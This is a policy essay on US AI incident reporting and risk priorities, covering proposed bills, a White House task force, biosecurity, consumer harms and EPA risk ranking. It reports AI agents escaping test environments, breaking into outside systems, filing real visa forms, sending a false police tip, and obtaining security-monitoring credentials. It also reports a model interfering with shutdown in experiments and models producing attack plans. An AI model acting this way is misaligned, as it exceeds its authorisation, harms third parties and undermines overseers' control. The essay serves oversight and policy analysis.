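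News coverage can fill some of the gaps. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects public accounts of AI incidents. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classifies the break-in as direct harm to property. The monitor requires nothing from developers, but it can record only what somebody has made public. The entry is dated July 20, a day before OpenAI's statement, and could not identify whose model was responsible.

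### Should a board begin with reporting?

Rep. Nathaniel Moran's best argument for his bill, H.R. 9477, is that the government cannot set sensible priorities if nobody tells it what is going wrong. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, said the country had "no clear and formal mechanism" for finding out. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that he presented the bill as an early-warning mechanism. If the board also knew how much people used each tool, incident reports could help it estimate how often AI tools fail, an estimate the 2024 sector assessments lacked.

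Aviation shows what can happen without such a system. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

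AI developers were in a similar position in 2026. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. If a government office had received OpenAI's May observation and passed on a warning without naming the company, Anthropic and Meta might have checked their test networks earlier.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* (2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes a design for this kind of exchange. A federal coordinator would receive reports of dangerous new abilities and pass them to the agencies that could prepare for them. The design is especially good at getting information to the right people. For example, a hospital regulator could receive a report about an AI agent and patient records without having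 to read every other report about AI agents.

Companies' main reason to resist incident reporting is legal exposure. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. A company that expects a subpoena will have lawyers write its incident reports and disclose as little as the law allows.

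The two mandatory bills have very different rules on using reports against the developers that submit them. Moran's bill would bar the use of a report as evidence against its developer in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Prosecutors and victims could still build a case from other evidence. The FRONTIER Act would keep reports confidential but send them to any state attorney general who asks to join the system. Section 4 does not stop those officials from using a report as the starting point for a case under state law.

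Moran's approach would probably produce more candid reports, but it goes further than it needs to by also forbidding any government to use the information to regulate the developer. Suppose three companies reported that agents had escaped through the same weakness in their test networks. Commerce could act to prevent an immediate danger, but the companies could challenge a permanent rule for relying on their reports. Aviation has a better arrangement. Since 1976, NASA, which does not regulate pilots, has collected their confidential reports, removed the names and published the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration can then use those lessons to write rules.

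Penalties of up to $2 million a day under Moran's bill and $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act would encourage reporting only if someone outside the company could find out that a report was missing, and an employee is the most likely person to tell them. The FRONTIER Act lets members of the public, including employees, report critical safety incidents in confidence, but section 4 does not protect employees who do so from dismissal. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. The group supports some of the bill's direction but also objects to language that would override state safeguards. Its objection about whistleblowers seems right to the extent that the most useful report in this case might have come from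 an engineer who disagreed with the decision on June 27.

Even a willing company can only report what it detects. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for part of the company's security monitoring, and a more careful agent might have used them to hide its activity. This is one reason to pair reporting with outside evaluators, who can look for events that the company's monitoring missed.

A new reporting office would also need staff to read the reports it received. The earlier discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than its normal salary scale allows. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced has neither provision and creates the new Under Secretary position only in a definition. The post also expresses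 doubt that a new office would do better than CAISI, which the bill does not mention. An office with too few analysts could build up a backlog, as NIST did with the National Vulnerability Database when reports arrived faster than analysts could process them.

None of these problems is a good reason to put reporting off. A reporting system takes months to set up, and the later it starts, the later the board learns which problems are common. The staffing problem is a reason to start narrowly, by requiring reports only when an agent gets past the limits of its test or enters somebody else's systems. There may be few enough of those for a small staff to read every one. Hospitals, utilities and the public could report voluntarily, and the board could add mandatory categories once it knew how many reports its analysts could handle.

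A board that did only this would have little to read at first. Either mandatory bill would give Commerce up to 180 days to set up the system, and NIST would have a year to open Warner's database. In the meantime, the board could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the records of the break-ins they have already acknowledged. Those records would help the staff write a better reporting form by showing which small events came before the large ones, and by how many weeks.

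## The Super Intelligence Force: three risk areas in 120 days

While those bills waited in Congress, the White House began building its own reporting system. The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for it. President Trump announced the group on October 4, 2026 to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (quoted in ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its leaders have since picked three risks to study and have until February to decide how the government should handle them.

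### The accord with six companies

On September 29, five days before the announcement, Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up for frontier models. Staff would monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not break into other systems. A separate internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor would check it again. An independent committee of each company's board would receive all these reports and make sure that the problems are fixed.

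Public companies handle their accounts in much the same way, and the Enron case is a reason to worry about the auditors. In 2000 Enron, an energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. The accord creates no such inspector, and AI has no equivalent of accounting standards, so a developer and the auditor it pays would have to decide between themselves what counts as a working control.

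The board committee may be the most useful of the four layers. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If directors had received those warnings themselves, they could have asked what management was doing about them.

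Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote more approvingly that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories left open turning the measures into law later. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

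### The leaders and the charter

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Brooks (2026), in *White House Super Intelligence Force Signals New AI Era*, expected them to report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They are supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, public interest groups, religious organisations and consumers.

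They adopted a charter at their first official meeting on October 15, which started the 120-day clock, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, first reported. The time runs out on February 12, 2027. At the meeting they agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
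- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- model control and accountability

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its refusals) and other problems. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

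The council is an awkward choice to write a report on accountability. It can have up to 24 members, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Sacks is a co-chair, and the appointees include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe*). So two men who signed the accord may help judge whether companies like theirs control their models, under a co-chair who has already praised the companies for it. They know the technology, and the council would be weaker without members who do. But the task force could ask members not to work on the chapter about their own firms' conduct, and it could publish the names of the people who draft that chapter.

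### Twenty visa applications

The task force had its first case before it had a charter. Anthropic had been testing whether a model could complete a practice copy of a government form. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), when the practice page failed to load or the model closed it, the model went to the State Department's real website and applied for visas there. It submitted one incomplete application in May and 19 in August.

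The State Department processed none of them, and an official there said nobody had compromised its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) also reported that an Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Cross adds two smaller cases. One agent used a design flaw in a state website to get public data without paying the usual fee, and another tried to use access tokens to reach government property maps.

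The incident did little damage, but on October 9 the four leaders responded by announcing that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. They said this process was "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

They did not cite a statute either. They referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, which seems to mean the accord, but the accord's reports go to a company's own board, not to the government. The administration can also pressure developers in other ways. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Ferguson's commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, although it might be hard to argue that breaking a promise to the President deceives a consumer.

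The reaction was probably so strong for two reasons. The victims were government offices, and the leaders' list of federal responsibilities began with protecting the government's own systems. The case was also one of several such incidents. In September OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted with the websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in ways the company did not expect. One agent reportedly used credentials it had found online to reach Census Bureau data.

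The faster reporting that the leaders demanded would have removed only a small part of the delay. The model filed its first application in May. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, during a review it had begun in July, and told the State Department on October 8. More than four months passed before the company knew, and about two weeks more before it told anyone. Even under a rule requiring disclosure within an hour of discovery, the State Department would not have learned of the incidents until late September. To get earlier warnings, the task force would have to ask how often developers search the records of their agents' actions, and what they search for.

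Michael's planned system could also miss a case like this one. Anybody can fill in a public visa form, so the model could do so without a breach, hack or jailbreak, and the event would have to go under "other problems". Cross writes that it was not a frontier model. A reporting rule that covered only the most capable models would therefore have excluded an incident that the task force treated as a national security matter. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent acts on a real system without its operator's authorisation, whatever the model's size.

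### Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure

This is the best documented of the three areas, because attackers already exploit new software flaws faster than hospitals and utilities can install the fixes. The task force would add little by proving it again, and could do more about a newer problem that Senators Cantwell and Rounds raised in their November letter to Clayton. Greig and Smalley reported that AI agents increasingly access people's bank accounts, and that several American banks have said they cannot tell whether an agent is rogue or getting data for the customer.

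Some customers use agents to do their banking, so a bank needs a way to keep out thieves' agents without blocking every agent. The senators want security standards for autonomous agents. One might require an agent to carry a credential showing who sent it and what that person has allowed it to do, which the bank could check before letting it into the account. No bank can create this standard alone, because the agents come from many developers, so it suits a body whose job is to bring companies and agencies together. The senators also proposed a national competition to shorten the time between discovering a serious flaw and protecting against it.

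### Biosecurity and dual-use applications

AI might help someone make a biological weapon that they could not have made without it. "Dual use" means that the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for weapons. A scientist who asks a model why a virus is growing poorly may be developing a vaccine or a weapon, and the model can't determine which from the question alone.

Lack of skill has stopped attackers before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but nobody is known to have caught the disease, largely because the cult had grown a strain that vets use in vaccines. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. Biosecurity officials worry about an AI adviser that could point out a mistake like the anthrax one to an attacker.

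Models clearly have much of the knowledge. In 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, tested them on practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory. Human experts with internet access got about 22% of the questions in their own specialities right. OpenAI's o3, a model now long out of date, got about 44%. In an Anthropic experiment that year, people who used Claude Opus 4 to help write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and released it with stricter safeguards.

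Building a weapon also takes laboratory work, and the evidence that AI helps with that is weaker. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on harmless tasks of the kind needed to build a virus, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, which is no real difference. The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with one today. Repeating it every year would be a good use of federal money.

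Trials like this also miss part of the danger. They can estimate how much AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not how many more people decide to try. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. If AI raises the chance to one in 2,000, the risk becomes five times as large. If it also leads 40 more people to try because the project looks feasible, the risk becomes 15 times as large. The government needs police work and intelligence to find out how many people are trying, which gives Clayton's office an advantage over any civilian testing centre.

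The head of Britain's MI6 warned in December that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Outsiders can't check the basis for this warning. There is more concrete evidence from the Government Accountability Office. In its tests in the spring of 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced plans for terrorist attacks, Greig and Smalley reported. The models' refusals failed in these tests, but the results don't show that the plans would have worked or that any of them involved a disease.

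A federal body has one especially good place to intervene. Somebody who wants to build a virus from its genetic code normally has to buy DNA, and many of the companies that make DNA to order compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. This check works even if the buyer used a model with no safeguards at all. But AI can weaken it. In 2025 scientists at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign known toxins so that the genetic sequences looked unfamiliar, and found that screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on an update, after which the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to function. (They did all of this on computers and never made the toxins.)

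The biosecurity section of Trump's own *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that institutions with federal research money buy only from companies that screen their orders and customers. It also proposed that these companies share information about suspicious buyers, because a customer turned away by one company can otherwise try the next. The science advisers could find out within 120 days how much of this the agencies have carried out. They should also ask about buyers with no federal money, whom the funding rule would not cover.

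Specialised biology models are another gap. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and anybody can download it. Its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly one-fiftieth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Its developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data. The bill would not have required this sensible precaution, and a skilled user might partly undo it. A task force that deals mainly with the six companies in the accord may never talk to the people who build such models. None of its four leaders comes from a health agency, although biosecurity makes up a third of the report they ordered.

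### Model control and accountability

Control is a concern because an agent might do serious damage, or hide what it is doing, before anyone can switch it off. Accountability means an identifiable person or company is responsible for the result.

There is now plenty of evidence that agents cross limits. By September, Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and then entered other organisations' systems without permission. Cross traces the visa case to persistence, a quality that customers pay for. A useful agent looks for another way when something blocks it, so one that loses its practice form may look for a real one. Developers cannot simply remove this persistence. They have to teach an agent which obstacles to work around and which are orders to stop, and the two can look alike to an agent during a task.

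There is less evidence that models resist their operators. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, told models to allow themselves to be shut down, then began a shutdown while they were solving maths problems. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in seven of 100 runs. That is worrying because the instruction was so plain, but the setting was artificial and the model could do little harm. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a case outside such experiments in which staff tried to stop a model and failed. In the cases they have disclosed, staff usually did not try to stop the model, either because no one was looking or because those who looked decided to carry on.

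Poor supervision is easier for the task force to examine than models that fight their operators. If those models were the main danger, the task force would need researchers who can study a model's internal workings, and it would have to wait for their results. To examine supervision, officials could ask each company to halt every running agent and time how long that takes. They could also plant a harmless forbidden action in a test and count the days until the company's monitors notice. These drills don't require agreement on why models misbehave, and a company can repeat them whenever it changes its systems. They would not catch a model that was good at hiding, so research into models' internal workings is still worth funding.

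Anthropic's repairs deserve the same sort of check. It switched off live internet access for agents in internal tests while it reviewed its security. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had since narrowed the access of models under evaluation and added more oversight. This should prevent another batch of visa applications, but customers will use the model on the live internet, and a company that never tests it there will learn about some faults from them. EconoTimes also reported that Anthropic will wait 14 days before its researchers may use a newly trained frontier model. An official could ask what tests the company runs in those 14 days and which result would make it wait longer.

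Accountability is harder. The task force called the use of government systems "fraudulent", but federal visa law, like the hacking statute, requires intent: it punishes people who knowingly make false statements. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that the model was making any, so a prosecutor may have no one to charge. Congress could make the operator responsible for an agent's actions in defined situations, much as an employer can owe damages for an employee's careless driving. The task force can't do this itself, and its first meeting did not discuss new laws. It could at least get the companies to name one person who is accountable for each test in which an agent can reach the internet.

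### What others wanted it to do first

Outside experts have urged the task force to adopt different priorities. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, proposed three: a self-regulatory organisation for the industry, the security of open-weight models, and talks with China (Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

Clayton knows one American model of self-regulation well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The SEC supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. This works because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong and because the SEC must approve the rules. An AI body with neither feature would be closer to a trade association. Microsoft and Amazon could stay out, as they did with the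 accord, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

Open-weight models are a gap in the accord, because its controls on deployment have little effect once strangers run copies on their own computers. Nguyen's third priority has little chance for now, since Trump's appointees are unlikely to spend their 120 days on it. Days before Nguyen made the proposal, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported.

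Mary Ellen Callahan would begin with the government's own expertise. Under Biden she ran the Homeland Security office that deals with weapons of mass destruction and wrote the department's 2024 report on AI and such weapons. Her 2026 Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, called for the government to start rebuilding that expertise now.

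Starting with expertise is the most practical of the suggestions. Each of the three areas needs people who can read a developer's logs or judge a virology test, and the civilian testing centre has gone months without a permanent director. Kupor, one of the four leaders, could help because his agency can let other agencies skip parts of the usual hiring process when they badly need a skill. He could do that under existing law, though he would need a new law to match the salaries that AI companies pay. An office can hire biologists and ask for shutdown drills in the same month, which answers the objection that putting expertise first postpones everything else.

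Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Biden's Commerce Secretary, doubts that the executive branch should settle these questions. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and representatives of the public. It would have six months to write a first report on four questions: what the federal government should be able to do, what developers and users of AI owe the public and how to enforce it, how companies and agencies should share warnings with each other, and which international agreements are most urgent. She would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies without waiting for the report.

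Her best precedent is a private task force. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to study how intelligence agencies should share information. Agencies began to follow its advice while the official 9/11 Commission was still at work. That commission took about 20 months, which suggests that six months is optimistic for a body chosen by two parties. If the new Congress set one up in January, a report delivered on time would arrive in July, five months after the deadline for Clayton's group. Still, its members would come from both parties, and it would examine enforcement, which Clayton's group has so far left vague.

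Some commentators want less caution. Frances Townsend, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, wrote in December in *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) that the task force could both strengthen national security and create opportunities. That is close to the purpose Trump gave it.

### Infrastructure without CISA

Trump's announcement included infrastructure operators among the groups the task force would deal with, but it did not mention CISA, the agency that deals with them every day. Geller (2026) noted the omission the following day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, he found that officials were still leaving CISA out of their public discussion of the task force.

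The closest thing to an official answer is that the task force does have a senior official who thinks about infrastructure. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, advises the President on cyber policy across the government, but his office is small and works on strategy. CISA has staff around the country who know which water company still runs a 20-year-old control system and whom to call there. A warning from Michael's reporting system is useful only if it reaches that person. Cantwell and Rounds, who want CISA to spread defensive AI tools, also asked Clayton to invite the agency to a meeting with developers and operators. Clayton had not commented on their letter when Greig and Smalley wrote about it the next day.

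CISA has lost many of its staff, and four leaders can decide faster than ten, so there is a case for leaving it out of the leadership, but leaving it out of the work is harder to defend. The 2024 board had good connections to infrastructure but no access to unreleased models, and the task force has the opposite weakness. If CISA took charge of distributing the warnings that Michael collects, the task force could have both the connections and the access.

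### An intelligence chief in charge

Clayton's position gives the task force some strengths. He oversees the agencies that track foreign hackers, and they might learn that a foreign service has stolen an American model before the company does. They can also look for groups trying to acquire dangerous germs. And they have long practice in making judgements from incomplete evidence and stating how confident they are, which the 2024 sector risk assessments lacked.

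The same agencies are less likely to notice a failure that no adversary caused. Clayton is aware of such failures, since he was the official who blamed November's outages on hurried patching. But American law and long-standing policy restrict, for good reason, what intelligence agencies may collect about people inside the United States, and most AI failures happen in American offices, hospitals and homes. A nurse whose triage tool gives bad advice would not think of telling the Director of National Intelligence, who would have to depend on the FDA and other civilian agencies to pass such cases on.

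Secrecy is another difficulty. After 2001, Baird's task force tried to change the habit of sharing information only with people who needed to know it. Most engineers at a water company have no security clearance, and if Michael's system classifies a developer's report, the other developers may repeat the mistake it describes.

Spies can also have a reason to keep a weakness open. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows for more than five years and told the company only after losing control of the hacking tool it had built. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the leaked tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. An agency that learned of a reliable jailbreak for a popular model would also be tempted to keep it secret, especially if foreign officials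 used the model too. In 2017 the government published the rules officials use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. The task force could write similar rules for flaws in AI models before its reporting system starts to collect reports of them, and give a civilian agency such as CISA the job of arguing for disclosure.

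## Harms the lists leave out, and how one agency checked its own priorities

The Super Intelligence Force's three areas of risk leave out most harm to ordinary consumers. On October 14, 2026, the day before the task force adopted its charter, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI over that kind of harm. The Federal Trade Commission sent document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.

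### The states' lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, so the complaints do not come only from Trump's opponents.

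The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that the chatbot has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has added a separate count about testing AI agents.

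OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the teenage version's protections did not work as intended.

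No court has yet ruled on whether the states' claims are true. Florida filed a similar suit in June, and the main ruling so far is a federal judge's decision to send that case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

Some of the background is better established. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2025 it also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people. The estimate measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT made them more or less likely to hurt themselves. To learn that, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use it.

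The states could win without anyone answering that question. Consumer protection laws are largely about misleading claims, so a state can generally succeed by proving that OpenAI deceived the public about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A verdict against OpenAI would be important, but a board could not use it to estimate how often the chatbot does harm.

The FTC is at an earlier stage. It began its inquiry in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Its October demands run to more than 50 pages for each company. They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned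 that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency uses such evidence to decide whether it has a case, so a demand for it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

Consumer harm is missing from the task force's list of risks even though one of its leaders, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, is investigating it.

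### Wrongful arrest and discrimination

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020 and accused him of stealing watches. A facial recognition program had wrongly matched an old driving licence photo of him to a blurred image from a shop's security camera. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would stop arresting people based on facial recognition alone.

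In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after a facial recognition match. Most of the people in the known cases are Black. In 2019 NIST tested 189 facial recognition programs, and many of them falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The best programs had much smaller differences, and the technology has improved since then, but a police department may not be using the best program.

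These mistaken arrests are much better established than most of the claims against OpenAI, because prosecutors dropped the charges against the people arrested. Nobody knows how common they are, since many police departments do not publish how often they use the software, and defendants may never learn that it led to their arrest. Eight mistakes would be an error rate of 0.08% if the software had led to 10,000 arrests, but 2% if it had led to 400.

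Discrimination in hiring is even harder to see. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In May 2025 a federal judge let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. The judge found the applicants' claims similar enough to proceed together but did not decide whether the software was biased.

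Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. At that scale, even a slight bias could keep many people from getting jobs, though no single rejection would look like an accident. The mandatory reporting bills would probably not cover Williams's arrest or Mobley's rejections, because they define incidents in terms of dangerous models.

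### What the incident counts can show

A board might try to choose between these harms by counting recorded incidents. The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reported that the OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026, after averaging more than 300 a month over the preceding period.

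The OECD therefore finds about as many incidents in a month as the database does in a year. Much of the gap probably comes from their different methods. The database is a "crowd-sourced repository of media reports" (Booth, 2026), so it depends on people submitting cases. The OECD gathers news stories automatically and also includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the database's totals for past years also keep changing. People have had less time to add cases from 2025, so the real increase may be larger than 55%.

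OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more useful than either total for understanding the mix of harms. It sorts the news stories into 14 themes, including synthetic media (such as deepfake videos), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Of those five, only cyberattacks are clearly on the task force's list. The OECD found that some themes made up a growing share of the coverage, while others declined or came and went.

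A declining share of press coverage does not mean less harm. Suppose the press publishes 100 stories about AI harm in one month, 20 of them about wrongful arrests. A year later it publishes 300 in a month, 30 of them about wrongful arrests. The share has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the number of stories about wrongful arrests has risen by half.

Counts based on press reports also overrepresent harms that reporters can see. Reporters can identify the victim of a wrongful arrest, who often has a lawyer, but a job applicant rejected by a program usually has no idea why. AI companies' own mistakes can also stay hidden. In a November suit over the Hugging Face break-in, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.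 Reporters had described only a fraction of those cases in any detail. If the figure is right, a board that relied on the news would have badly underestimated the problem.

Incident counts are least useful for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. If it were 10% a year, the chance would still be 59%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which estimate is right, although a board would want to respond very differently to the two levels of risk.

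### How the EPA ranked its own problems

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a similar problem. By the mid-1980s it was running dozens of programmes under laws that Congress had passed at different times, often in response to whichever kind of pollution had most recently alarmed the public. Nobody had checked whether the agency was focusing on the largest risks.

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency, asked 75 of its professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, they looked at four kinds of harm: cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and "welfare effects" such as hazy air or acid rain eating away at statues. A separate group ranked the problems for each kind of harm. The staff ranked the risk that remained after existing controls and ignored the cost of reducing it. Where data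 were missing, they used their judgement. They did not try to merge the four rankings into one, which would have meant deciding how many damaged lakes were as bad as one case of cancer.

They published the results in 1987 as "Unfinished Business", and found that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". The staff considered indoor air pollution and global warming relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites relatively low ones, while opinion polls showed the reverse. The EPA was spending heavily on waste sites and very little on the air inside people's homes, even though the cancer group had put radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, at or near the top of its list.

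The staff pointed out that some problems might be low risk because the EPA was already working on them, so they did not conclude that the agency had wasted its money. A board that studied AI would need the same caution. If banks lose little money to faulty fraud detection, that may be because their regulators watch it closely, and the losses could grow if the regulators stopped.

The EPA was nervous about admitting all this. In *Comparing Environmental Risks*, Davies recalls a meeting in the administrator's office about how to distribute the report. One person suggested giving it to Congress in a plain brown wrapper with no sign of who had written it, because no government agency had ever produced anything like it.

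The next administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, to review the work with newer data. In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the board urged the agency to put its effort where it could reduce risk the most, and to treat damage to nature as seriously as damage to human health. The board named several high-risk problems but did not rank all 31 again, partly because the data were too poor.

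States, cities and the EPA's regional offices then tried the method themselves. By the end of the 1990s, there were enough of these projects for Konisky's *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* to review how they had ranked threats to human health. The effect on the EPA's own spending was modest because its staff could not move money away from programmes that Congress required. Opponents of strict rules also cited the report, perhaps not as its authors wanted, to argue that every environmental protection should have to pass a cost-benefit test. LSU Law calls the report a "cudgel" in that fight.

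### What a ranking by experts can hide

Critics of such rankings object that experts can present moral choices as measurements. Even the decision to rank by total harm is a moral choice. One kind of pollution might make 1,000 people ill each year across the whole country, while another makes 100 people ill in a single town of 2,000. Ranking by total harm puts the first higher because it causes ten times as much illness, but each town resident's yearly risk is one in 20, compared with about one in 340,000 for people nationwide.

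A national total could make hazardous waste sites look unimportant while the people living next to them, who were disproportionately Black and Hispanic, bore most of the risk. In 1987, the same year EPA staff rated waste sites a low risk, the United Church of Christ published a national study of where companies had put commercial hazardous waste facilities. Race predicted the facilities' locations better than any other factor the study tested, including income.

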